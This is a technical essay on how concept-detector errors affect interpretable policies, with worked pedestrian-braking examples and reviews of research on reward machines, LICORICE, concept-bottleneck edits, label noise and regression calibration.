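A head that reads only the currently detected concepts has no record of earlier frames. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the detector's output changes from "present" to "absent" and the car drives on. Such a problem is called partially observable, because the current input doesn't contain everything that matters for the decision. The usual remedy is to add a memory, often a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state.

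Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study tasks with several stages. A reward machine is a readable diagram of these stages and the events that lead from one to the next. In their example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It has only a detector that estimates the probability that each cell contains gold. Li and colleagues prove that this is a partially observable problem in which the robot's current stage is hidden.

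The obvious way to keep a belief, updating it after every report as if the errors were independent, makes the robot overconfident when the detector repeats an error. Suppose the detector gives a pyrite cell a 0.6 chance of containing gold. After one dig, the robot's belief that it has gold is 0.6. After five digs in the same cell, its belief is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 0.99, although it has only received the same wrong answer five times. Li and colleagues warn that this mistake can lead to dangerous behaviour. They recommend training a model to estimate the stage directly from the whole history, since such a model can learn that repeated answers add no information.

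The same mistake could make a car with memory more dangerous than one without. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 0.001. After one "absent" report at 20% prevalence, the chance is 0.027, so a car without memory would brake. After five "absent" reports, a car that assumes independent errors calculates a chance of about 4 in a million and drives on, even though the true chance is still 0.027 if errors persist.

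Li and colleagues also prove that the quality of the detector doesn't change what the best policy can achieve if the policy sees the raw observations as well as the detector's output. The policies discussed here don't see the raw observations, so this result doesn't apply to them.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) go further by having the agent learn the reward machine from noisy labels. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office in a grid of 108 cells. Only two cells have coffee, so even if a sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, just 65% of its coffee reports are correct. Their method, Prob-IRM, uses Bayes' theorem to convert each report to a probability and tracks how likely the agent is to be at each stage of the task. It learns a new machine when these estimates no longer match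 how episodes end.

In the main experiments, noise affected only the sensors for the first step of each task. Prob-IRM solved the coffee task about as well as an agent given a correct reward machine, even when only 80% of the noisy sensor's reports were right. An older method that treats every report as correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A neural network with a general-purpose memory and no reward machine failed on the office tasks even with perfect sensors.

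However, these sensors were very good compared with the pedestrian detector. Sensitivity and specificity must both be about 0.995 for 80% of coffee reports to be right. If both were 0.9, only 15% would be right. Even at the 80% level, performance began to fall when the agent had to visit four places in order, and it dropped sharply at five. The learner needs error-free recordings to find the right machine, and each added step makes them rarer.

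False alarms also add up over an episode. With a specificity of 0.995, an episode of 500 steps without coffee has a roughly 90% chance of at least one false coffee report. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, the agent with the correct, handmade machine did worse than the one that learned its own. The handmade machine's estimate that the task was finished rose at every step and could end the episode early, while the learned machine's estimate rose more slowly. As with the 16.7-metre braking threshold, the machine that works best with noisy labels may not be the one that describes the task most accurately.

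### How the policy changes the errors

A policy affects which situations its detector faces. If the car stops and waits for pedestrians, it might spend twice as many frames in front of them. The 200 pedestrian frames would then become 400 out of 1,200, raising prevalence to 33% and the PPV from 0.69 to 0.82. A car that learns to prefer quiet streets encounters fewer pedestrians, so prevalence, the PPV and the attenuation factor all fall. In both cases, error rates measured under the old policy may be wrong for the new one.

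Sensitivity and specificity can also change. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the confusion-matrix approach to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a plane's position on a taxiway from camera images. On 11,108 test images, the network's accuracy was 84% when the plane was on the centre line, 36% when it was far to the right and 25% when it was far to the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that came mainly from planes following the line. An error that steers the plane off the line therefore makes the next error more likely.

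Their model includes this feedback because it has separate error rates for each position. In the model, a plane that is on the line and pointing straight ahead has a 39% chance of turning away at the next step, though the model divides positions and headings very coarsely. They also added a check that rejected 18% of the images as likely to mislead the network. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, and the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell. The model still assumes that the images seen at each position stay the same over time, so it would not account for a change in the weather.

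In reinforcement learning, the reward can also lead a policy to favour situations that its detector mislabels. Suppose a car can choose between a well-lit street and a dark underpass, with pedestrians in 20% of frames on both. The detector's sensitivity is 0.9 on the street and 0.5 in the underpass, and its specificity is 0.9 on both. The car brakes after every "present" report, with the earlier penalties of 1 for braking and 10 for a collision. If the training program also relies on the detector's reports to decide whether a pedestrian was there, it never records a collision. The average recorded penalty is then 0.26 per frame on the street and 0.18 in the underpass, so training favours the underpass, where the detector misses more pedestrians.

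| Route (1,000 frames) | Times the car brakes | Pedestrians missed | True penalty | Penalty computed from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit street | 260 | 20 | 460 | 260 |
| Dark underpass | 180 | 100 | 1,180 | 180 |

A car trained on the true penalty learns to avoid the underpass, while one trained on the reported penalty learns to prefer it. Experimental evidence of this effect in concept-based policies is scarce. Li and colleagues rule out the effect by assuming that the agent receives true rewards during training. Prob-IRM, by contrast, calculates rewards from the agent's belief that it has finished the task, so it could in principle reward an agent for collecting false alarms.

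### LICORICE

Ye and colleagues designed the alternating training in LICORICE partly to deal with this feedback. An untrained policy sees different situations from a trained one, so a detector that learns only from early frames may fail later. Because labels are also expensive, LICORICE uses a fixed number of them, spread over several rounds. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and collect 4 to 10 times as many frames as the round can afford to label. Keep only a random 2% or 10% of the frames encountered, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
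2. Train five trial detectors on the labels so far, and pick the frames on which they disagree most.
3. Ask the annotator to label those frames, and repeat step 2 until the round's labels run out.
4. Train the main detector on all labels collected so far. Then freeze it and train the head by trial and error.

Ye and colleagues tested this in five environments: balancing a pole on a cart (PixelCartPole), fetching a key to open a door (DoorKey), avoiding moving balls (DynamicObstacles), and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The heads were small neural networks. The concept labels came from either the game's own record of the true concepts or OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o. Rewards are percentages of the reward a policy earns with true concepts. Concept error is the share of wrong labels, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

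| Environment | Labels | Concept error, true labels | Reward, true labels | Concept error, GPT-4o | Reward, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 0.02 | 100% | 0.25 | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.31 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.00 | 99% | 0.13 | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.98 | 22% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 0.24 | 100% | 0.71 | 13% |

Feedback mattered more in some environments than in others. When Ye and colleagues used a single round in PixelCartPole, with true labels, the reward fell from 100% to 53% and the concept error rose from 0.02 to 0.08. An untrained policy soon drops the pole, so its frames presumably contain few examples of the steady balancing that a good policy needs to recognise. In DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing, a single round lowered the reward by at most two percentage points, but the concept error roughly doubled in DoorKey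 and almost tripled in Boxing, which a designer who monitored only the reward would have missed.

With GPT-4o as the annotator, the trained detectors in the first three environments made almost exactly as many errors as GPT-4o. More labels didn't reliably raise the reward. In DoorKey, going from 100 to 300 labels raised it from 71% to 83%, but in Boxing, going from 1,000 to 3,000 lowered it from 34% to 22%. In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o's largest errors were in the speeds of the cart and the pole, which it had to infer by comparing several frames.

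Concept error alone is a poor guide to reward. A Pong policy whose concept detector was trained on only 1,000 true labels reached 99% of the maximum reward, even though 65% of the detector's labels were wrong. The GPT-4o version had a similar error rate, 71%, but reached 13% of the maximum. Each Pong concept has dozens or hundreds of possible values, and a label counts as wrong even if it is off by one. The detector trained on true labels probably made mostly small errors, while GPT-4o probably made mostly large ones.

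In another test, Ye and colleagues added errors after training, changing each concept at random with probability 0.2 in three environments and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in PixelCartPole. Rewards dropped substantially, then recovered as they corrected the concepts one by one. The test was harsh, because DoorKey has twelve concepts, which are all right in only 7% of frames, and the pole's angle in PixelCartPole only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21. These heads had also learned from nearly correct concepts, while the heads in the GPT-4o experiments could adapt to their detector's mistakes during training. Errors that first appear after training are a practical concern for robots, since Zabounidis and colleagues found that wrong concepts were especially common when they moved policies from simulation to real machines.

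GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is far behind current models, so its failures in three environments are weak evidence about what a newer annotator could do. Two more recent methods allow for errors in a model's labels or definitions. *CDE* (2025) treats a vision-language model's output as noisy training data instead of feeding it directly to the policy. *GRAIL* (2026) has a language model write a first definition of a concept such as "left", which then guides the agent as it learns what the concept means in a particular game. Neither paper shows how much a better annotator would improve LICORICE.

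## What explanations and concept edits then mean

A policy with a readable head can log a reason for every action, such as "braked because a pedestrian was present". This reason is true of the computation if detecting a pedestrian led the head to brake, and true of the world if a pedestrian was really there. The two would always agree if the detector were perfect, but many reasons based on the pedestrian detector are true only of the computation. The same gap affects weights, counterfactual explanations and manual corrections to concepts.

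### How often a stated reason is false

Suppose the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. Every logged reason then correctly identifies what caused the policy to brake, even when no pedestrian is present. At 20% prevalence, 80 of the 260 braking events (31%) are such false alarms. On the road with 2% prevalence, the share rises to 84% (98 of 116). The detector would need a specificity of about 0.999 to reduce the share to 5% on that quieter road at the same sensitivity.

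The opposite reason, "drove on because no pedestrian was present", is false in only 3% of cases at 20% prevalence and 0.2% at 2% prevalence. However, each false reason means the detector missed a pedestrian, so the share of false reasons is a poor measure of danger.

### Weights read as importance

People often read a linear head's weights as a ranking of what matters. The pedestrian weight of 0.67 correctly describes the head's computation, but the driver's weight would be 1.

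To explain a single decision, analysts often use Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. Analysts disagree about how to treat the inputs still hidden. An interventional method fills them in without regard to the known inputs, while an observational method fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) pose this choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and argue that the answer depends on the application. A different method did better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

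Suppose a policy receives reports of both pedestrians and zebra crossings but brakes only on pedestrian reports. In a frame with both, its output is 1, which is 0.74 above its average of 0.26. The interventional method attributes all of this difference to the pedestrian report. With the crossing frequencies used earlier, the observational method attributes 0.57 to the pedestrian report and 0.17 to the crossing. The crossing gets a share because pedestrian reports are more common at crossings, even though the policy ignores crossings.

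The observational method doesn't make the explanation true of the world either. Its data are the detector's outputs, so an explanation that is "true to the data" is true to the detected concepts, errors included. If the policy received the true pedestrian values instead, the crossing's share would be 0.22.

Each method has practical problems too. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that the interventional method tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, while methods that respect the correlations inherit any errors in estimating them. An outsider who has only logged inputs and outputs, without access to the model, can't use the interventional method. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most such scores measure associations, not causal effects, and confusing the two is a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

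### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome, as in "without the pedestrian, the car would not have braked". Koh and colleagues more carefully refer to the detected concept in their x-ray example, which begins "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow". They stress that they change a concept's value inside the model, not in reality. For example, swelling may be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling can then improve the model's prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not affect the arthritis.

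The sentence about the pedestrian leaves out this qualification, so it is a claim about the street. We can check it on the 260 frames in which the car brakes. In 80 of them there is no pedestrian to remove. Removing the pedestrian from the other 180 leaves frames without one, and the detector raises a false alarm in 10% of such frames. If that rate applies here, the car would have braked anyway in 18 of the 180, and the explanation is true in the remaining 162.

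| Claim about a braking event | True at 20% prevalence | True at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reported a pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
| If it had reported "absent", the car would have driven on | 100% | 100% |
| A pedestrian was there | 69% | 16% |
| A pedestrian was there, and without them the car would have driven on | 62% | 14% |

The last row could be much lower for a detector that relies on the wrong part of the image. In the extreme case, a detector detects pedestrians entirely from the surroundings, such as crossings and pavements, so removing the pedestrian would never change its output. The stated reason could still be true in 69% of braking events, but the counterfactual explanation would be true in none.

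An overseer can test for this by changing the image instead of the detected concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, manipulation means editing the raw input to add or remove a concept, for example by enhancing the dots on a skin image until the detector finds them. Confirmation means overwriting the detector's output. Painting the pedestrian out of the frame tests the detector and the head together, while overwriting the output tests only the head.

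Neither test shows how the driver decided. The linear head that takes crossings as an input gives them a weight of 0.32, so its score would have been 0.32 lower without the crossing. But the driver who supplied its training data ignored crossings.

### Why a correct edit can fail

A concept edit, which the literature calls an intervention, is usually a confirmation. For example, an overseer might see a pedestrian whom the detector missed and change "absent" to "present".

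A sequential head, fitted to the detector's reports, gives a braking score of 0.03 when the report is "absent" and 0.69 when it is "present". An overseer who changes "absent" to "present" therefore raises the score by 0.67, although a real pedestrian raises the driver's chance of braking by 1. The overseer is certain that the pedestrian is there, but the head has no input that distinguishes a person's correction from a detector report, and 31% of the detector's "present" reports are wrong.

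Whether the smaller change matters depends on the threshold for braking. With the earlier penalties of 1 for braking and 10 for a collision, the car should brake when the score is above 0.1, so a score of 0.69 is enough. But on the road with 1% prevalence, a person marking the pedestrian "present" gives a score of only 0.083, so the car would drive on even if the pedestrian was certainly there.

A tree or rule can fail in a similar way. The rule learned from the zebra crossing data is "brake if a pedestrian is present and there is a crossing". If someone corrected every concept in every frame, this rule's 8 false alarms would disappear, but its missed pedestrians would fall only from 74 to 60, because 60 pedestrians are not at a crossing. With the same corrections, the simpler rule "brake if a pedestrian is present" would make no mistakes.

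Even a successful edit fixes only one case. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that the flaw in the detector remains, so similar errors may recur. In a moving car, the same error may well recur in the next frame. The paper proposes adding the corrected cases to the training data without retraining from scratch.

### Heads fitted to true concepts

Correcting a concept has its full effect when the head was trained independently, on true concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) still recommends sequential training, in which the head learns from detected concepts, the same kind of input it receives in use. Edits then create the opposite mismatch, because they give the head more reliable values than those it learned from.

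The early results of Koh and colleagues fit this account. On x-rays, the independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, and correcting just two of them reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Edits also worked best on the independent model for birds, though part of that advantage may arise because the sequential and joint bird heads took raw scores with no fixed maximum as input. The experimenters therefore had to choose a number that meant "certainly present", and they used the 95th percentile of the training scores. When they trained a joint model whose head took probabilities instead, edits worked better, but the error without edits rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

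Koh and colleagues found that, on x-rays, concept edits helped a linear head less than they helped a small neural network, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. They could not explain why. This is a concern for readable policies because a linear head is easier to read than a neural network.

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) also found that edits generally worked best on independent models. On SkinCon, where models classify skin photographs as benign or malignant, correcting concepts increased the error of sequential and joint models, whichever concepts were corrected first. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too limited and that leakage had been helping the uncorrected models.

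Zhang and colleagues propose a head that may avoid the shrinkage while keeping sequential training. For each class, it stores a list of zeros and ones showing which concepts a typical member should have, and it picks the class whose list is closest to the detected concepts. Correcting a score from 0.1 to 1 changes the distance to each list by 0.9, however unreliable the detector was during training. Detector errors can't shrink an entry, because each entry is either zero or one, though they can still make it wrong.

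### What one wrong concept costs

Shin and colleagues sorted bird images by how many concepts the detector got wrong. A single wrong concept was associated with a 25% increase in task error. They presumably mean percentage points, since correcting every concept reduced the error to zero. Images with a wrong concept may also have less certain scores for other concepts, so the increase may not come from that concept alone.

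The effect of one concept error depends on the head. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and accepts a board only if all 27 are correct. If the model wrongly marks even one as incorrect, it rejects a valid board. If each concept has an independent 1% chance of error, the model rejects 24% of valid boards, and at 10% it rejects 94%. A car that must meet many conditions before it may proceed would stop needlessly for the same reason.

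Correcting the least certain concepts first can save a lot of work. On birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts per image to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with those whose scores were closest to 0.5. This order may also help policies that read hard yes-or-no labels. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that models using such labels start with low accuracy and improve slowly until a person has corrected many concepts. Shin and colleagues also found that hard labels started out worse, but the gap shrank much faster when they corrected the least certain concepts first.

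Some edits increase error. People commonly mark a concept as absent when the relevant part of the image isn't visible. When Shin and colleagues did this on bird images for which the detector had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. An overseer of a driving policy would make the same mistake by marking "no pedestrian" because a van blocks the view.

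*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports how many answers concept edits fixed and how many they spoiled. On birds, the edits raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the wrong answers and spoiled 10% of the right ones, or about 830 and 440 answers in a test set of 5,794 images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they fixed 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3% of the right ones. These figures come from mild edits, which gave the best balance between fixing and spoiling answers.

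Some of the concept values treated as true in such tests are wrong. According to *Measuring What Matters*, at least six of the ten datasets most used for these models have noisy concept labels, including the bird photographs. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same concept values. But some black terns have white underparts, unlike most of their species. Shin and colleagues found that the model recognised such birds only when it wrongly labelled their underparts black, so correcting the label could turn a right answer into a wrong one. When they trained without majority voting, correcting randomly chosen or uncertain concepts no longer reduced the error. The edit results on birds therefore depend partly on concept values that describe the species instead of the bird in the photograph.

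### When the training labels are wrong

Park and colleagues studied how wrong concept labels in the training data limit later edits. They used the bird photographs (112 concepts, 200 species) and a set of animal photographs (85 concepts, 50 classes). They flipped each concept label independently with a probability of 10% to 40%. They also replaced species labels at the same rates, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

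The main experiments used a linear head and independent training, which normally fits the head to the true concepts. Here, the head learned from the flipped labels instead. The table shows the results for birds.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
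| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, the model with every concept corrected did worse than the clean model with no corrections. A few wrong corrections did little harm to the clean model but made the models trained with noise clearly worse.

A concept accuracy of 85.4% is only about five percentage points higher than a detector would score by always outputting "absent" on the bird data, where 80% of concepts are absent according to Shin and colleagues.

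The damage was also uneven across concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if it loses more accuracy than the average concept, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn. Flipping does affect the labels of rare concepts most. If a concept is present in 10% of images and 40% of labels are flipped, only 14% of its "present" labels are correct.

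The concept weights also changed. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" and "yellow upper tail" were among the five most important concepts in the clean model but had almost no weight at 40% noise. "Rufous upperparts" and "orange upper tail" were now among the top five, and "orange upper tail" had a negative weight. This is evidence that importance moved between concepts, but it doesn't show that noise reversed a sign, because the paper doesn't give the clean model's weight for "orange upper tail".

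Label errors shrink a concept's weight by a factor that depends on its prevalence, so they can change which species scores highest and lower the ceiling on edits. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would leave the highest-scoring species unchanged. By the one-concept formula, flipping 40% of labels leaves 20% of the weight for a concept present in half the images, and only 7% for one present in a tenth of them. Random variation in the fitted weights can then easily outweigh the remaining weight.

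Comparing the training arrangements suggests that much of the damage is in the head. Independent and sequential models used the same detectors, so any difference between them must come from the head. On the animal photographs, flipping 40% of labels reduced concept accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.3%. Yet task accuracy was 41.9% for the independent model and 70.1% for the sequential one, whose head had learned from the detector's output instead of the flipped labels. On birds with 30% of labels flipped, task accuracy was 23.3% for the independent model and 47.0% for the sequential one.

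Joint models made the best decisions under heavy noise but had the least trustworthy concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, the joint bird model still identified half the birds, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%, far below the accuracy of always predicting that a concept is absent. The concepts evidently carried information about the species that their names didn't describe.

Consistently wrong labels may produce a similar result. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the concepts for each bird species, and its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 50.3% when 20% of labels were flipped at random. ChatGPT gave every bird of a species the same labels, so the head could probably use them to identify the species whether or not they were true. The model's explanations would often be false,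 despite its higher accuracy.

All of this concerns errors in the training labels, not errors that first appear in use. If the labels are right and the detector fails only in bad weather, an independent head still has the right weights, and correcting the concepts restores the right decision. When Ye and colleagues added errors to trained policies in LICORICE, rewards recovered as they corrected the concepts. The falling ceiling that Park and colleagues found applies to policies trained on unreliable labels, and is little evidence about a well-trained detector that fails in fog.

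### Two remedies for label noise

The first remedy that Park and colleagues tested changes the training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for network parameters w that keep the loss low even after the most harmful small change ε:

min over w of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + ε)].

The number ρ limits the size of the change. The idea is that parameters that depend on a delicate fit to individual labels are more likely to have fitted incorrect labels.

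| Labels flipped | Birds, ordinary training | Birds, sharpness-aware | Animals, ordinary training | Animals, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

The gain grew with the noise for animals, as expected of a remedy for wrong labels, but for birds it was largest with clean labels, which suggests that the method improves training in general. The method improved accuracy on the susceptible bird concepts by about four percentage points at both noise levels, but with 40% of labels flipped, predictions of those concepts were still wrong more than half the time.

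The second remedy is to correct the concepts with the highest entropy, those whose scores are closest to 0.5. With 20% of bird labels flipped, ten such corrections per image raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten random corrections raised it to 62.1%. Combining the two remedies gave 85.1%. However, ten corrections also helped the clean model, which reached 87.0% with ordinary training. With 40% of labels flipped, the two remedies together reached only 12.4% with ten corrections.

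Choosing concepts by entropy works only if the detector's uncertain scores are the ones most likely to be wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when training data are scarce or some concepts are rare. If the pedestrian detector misses someone in low sun and scores the frame 0.01, an overseer using this method would check "pedestrian present" last or nearly last.

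## Regression calibration and calibrated detector scores

A sequential head receives the same number, 1, whether a person corrects a concept to "present" or a detector reports it as present. Regression calibration distinguishes these cases by replacing each detected concept with the expected value of the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the probability that the concept is present. A review cited in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* found that regression calibration was the most common correction for measurement error in studies of exposure and health.

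### The method

Let Z stand for the head's other inputs, such as the car's speed or other concepts.

1. Collect data on the detector's errors. Validation labels are best: a person records the true concept C in a few hundred frames for which W and Z are also known. If nobody can establish the truth, repeated measurements with independent errors can serve instead.
2. Use these data to estimate Ĉ = E[C | W, Z].
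3. Calculate Ĉ for every training frame and put it in place of W.
4. Fit the head to Ĉ and Z in the usual way. On the road, the policy makes the same replacement before the head runs.
5. Bootstrap both stages together: draw new samples with replacement from the validation frames and the training frames, repeat steps 2 to 4, and do this many times. The spread of the weights shows how uncertain they are.

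Leaving step 2 out of the bootstrap makes the weights look more precise than they are. With 200 validation frames, the corrected weight in the running example has a standard error of about 0.10, no matter how many frames the head trains on.

For a linear head with non-differential error, the proof that this recovers the true weights takes two lines:

E[A | C, W, Z] = α + βC + γZ

E[A | W, Z] = α + β E[C | W, Z] + γZ = α + βĈ + γZ.

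The first line holds because the error is non-differential. The second line averages the first over the possible values of C. So the average action depends on Ĉ exactly as it depends on C, and least squares finds α, β and γ given enough data. The only other requirement is that W carries some information about C that Z lacks.

### One yes-or-no concept

In the running example, the head has no other inputs, so calibration replaces the 0 for "absent" with 0.027 and the 1 for "present" with 0.692. The driver brakes at these same rates after the two reports, so the fitted weight is 1, which is the driver's true weight.

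| | Ordinary sequential head | Head after regression calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the pedestrian concept | 0.67 | 1 |
| Braking score after "absent" | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Braking score after "present" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Braking score when a person confirms a pedestrian | 0.69 | 1 |

The two heads give the same score after each report, so they make the same decisions at any threshold. No correction of this kind could improve those decisions, because the policy still distinguishes only two cases. The correction does improve the stated reason, which now describes the driver, and the response to concept edits. On the road with 1% prevalence, the car with the ordinary head drove on even after a person had marked a pedestrian "present". Now the same edit enters a 1 and the car brakes.

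With several concepts, calibration can change decisions too. In the zebra crossing example, an ordinary linear head gives a score of 0.53 when the detector reports a pedestrian away from a crossing. With a threshold of 0.5 the car brakes, although only 43% of those frames contain a pedestrian. After calibration the score is 0.43 and the car drives on. The calibrated policy then follows the same "pedestrian and crossing" rule as a tree fitted to these frames, making fewer mistakes than the uncalibrated head but missing more pedestrians. The calibration step can produce this rule because it has a separate value for each combination of report and crossing, whereas a linear head can only add up its inputs.

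This makes the policy harder to read. The calibrated head gives crossings a weight of 0, which matches the driver. But a crossing still raises the head's pedestrian input, so an overseer has to read both the calibration table and the head to know what influences the car.

### Calibrated on average, or for everything the head reads

A detector score that already equals E[C | W, Z] needs no correction. But many scores that engineers call calibrated are right only on average over all frames with the same score. The zebra crossing data show the difference.

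| Detector's report | Crossing | Share of frames with a pedestrian | Score calibrated only on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Present | No | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Absent | No | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With the score in the last column, a linear head's weight on the pedestrian rises from 0.54 to 0.81, but its false weight on crossings stays at 0.32. With the values in the third column, the head has the correct weights of 1 on the pedestrian and 0 on crossings.

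*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* states that the error remaining after calibration, C − Ĉ, must be uncorrelated with the model's other inputs. The last column violates this condition. At crossings, the average score is 0.43, but 64% of frames contain a pedestrian; elsewhere, the average score is 0.13, but only 8% of frames do. An engineer can check for this by grouping validation frames by each of the head's other inputs and comparing the average score with the share of true cases in each group.

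An ideal network, whose score is exactly the probability of a pedestrian given the whole image, would pass this check for every concept that comes from the same image. For example, a crossing detected in that image would add no information about whether a pedestrian is present. Inputs from elsewhere, such as a map, could still add information, and real networks only approximate this probability.

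### Soft scores and leakage

Soft scores can improve decisions because they distinguish more cases than hard labels. Suppose the detector can mark its "present" reports as confident or unsure. On the road with 20% prevalence, 130 of its 140 confident reports and 50 of its 120 unsure reports are right. Its overall sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9. On the road with 1% prevalence, where the best policy with hard labels was never to brake, a confident report is right 34% of the time. Under the penalties used earlier, braking only after confident reports reduces the total penalty from 100 to 54 per thousand frames.

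Against this stands the greater room for leakage. Calibration closes some leaks. The leaky "pedestrian" score in the earlier example was 0.30 at red lights and 0.02 on open road. None of the frames scored 0.30 contain a pedestrian, so a calibration table would turn 0.30 into 0, the same value as open road. (A smooth rescaling of the scores would keep the two apart, and the leak would survive.)

A calibrated score can also leak. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* (Jakob and Heinrich, 2026) predicted average years of schooling in 2,457 Mexican municipalities from tweets, using features such as spelling mistakes, topics and the number of users. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in schooling. The paper then compared the slopes a researcher would get from true and predicted schooling.

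| Measure of schooling | Slope when schooling explains wealth | Slope when wealth explains schooling |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predicted | 0.794 | 0.549 |
| Predicted, after a correction | 0.577 | 0.748 |

Predicted schooling gives too steep a slope when used as an input, and the same happened with all eight education measures they tried in Mexico and the United States. They attribute the excess mostly to the model predicting too much schooling for the least educated places and too little for the most educated. That explanation is doubtful, because every imperfect calibrated score does this, and the two-line proof shows that it doesn't bias the slope of an input. Their published figures imply that the predictions were almost perfectly calibrated on average, so places with one more predicted year of schooling had about one more actual year.

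Leakage, which Jakob and Heinrich call "correlated learning", is the more likely cause. The tweet features explained 64% of the variation in wealth, while true schooling explained only 57%, so the features evidently contained information about wealth that had nothing to do with schooling. Some of that information probably reached the predictions.

The correction in the last row penalised the model for overpredicting low values and underpredicting high ones. It made the slope of the input worse, at 0.577, because it changed the error from roughly Berkson to roughly classical, and classical error shrinks slopes.

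### Warnings about predicted values

The last column of that table shows that the same prediction can work well in one role and badly in another. Predicted schooling was far too flat as an outcome until the correction removed the shrinkage. *A Warning About Using Predicted Values From Regression Models for Epidemiologic Inquiry* (Ogburn et al., 2021) used simulations and real data to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome predicted by a separate model. The bias could go in any direction and could create an effect where none existed. For policies, the warning applies most directly to heads that learn from predicted actions, for example when a second network predicts from video whether the driver braked.

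The condition in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* matters more for detected concepts because they are inputs. Economists face the same problem with AI-generated inputs. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that treating such variables as ordinary data biases estimates and makes confidence intervals invalid.

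*A Warning about Using Predicted Values to Estimate Descriptive Measures* (Ross, Keil and colleagues, 2023) extends the caution to simple descriptions of a population. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often the car meets pedestrians. Adding up the calibrated values gives 260 × 0.692 + 740 × 0.027, or the correct 200 frames per thousand, whereas counting "present" reports gives 260. But calibrated values vary less than the true values, so they would understate how much streets differ from one another.

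### Logistic heads and thresholds

The proof relies on the head being linear. A logistic head passes its weighted sum through the S-shaped curve H(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the average of a curve isn't the curve at the average. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that the quality of the approximation then depends on how sharply the curve bends and how large the measurement error is. Spicker and Wallace give a formula for the logistic case:

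P(A = 1 | W, Z) ≈ H[(α + βĈ + γZ) / √(1 + β²V/1.7²)],

where V is the variance of the true concept around Ĉ. The square root shrinks every weight. For a concept score with a reliability of 0.7, V is 0.3. A true weight of 1 then comes out 5% too small, which hardly matters, but a true weight of 4 comes out 39% too small.

For a single yes-or-no concept there is an exact expression:

P(A = 1 | W) = (1 − Ĉ) H(α) + Ĉ H(α + β).

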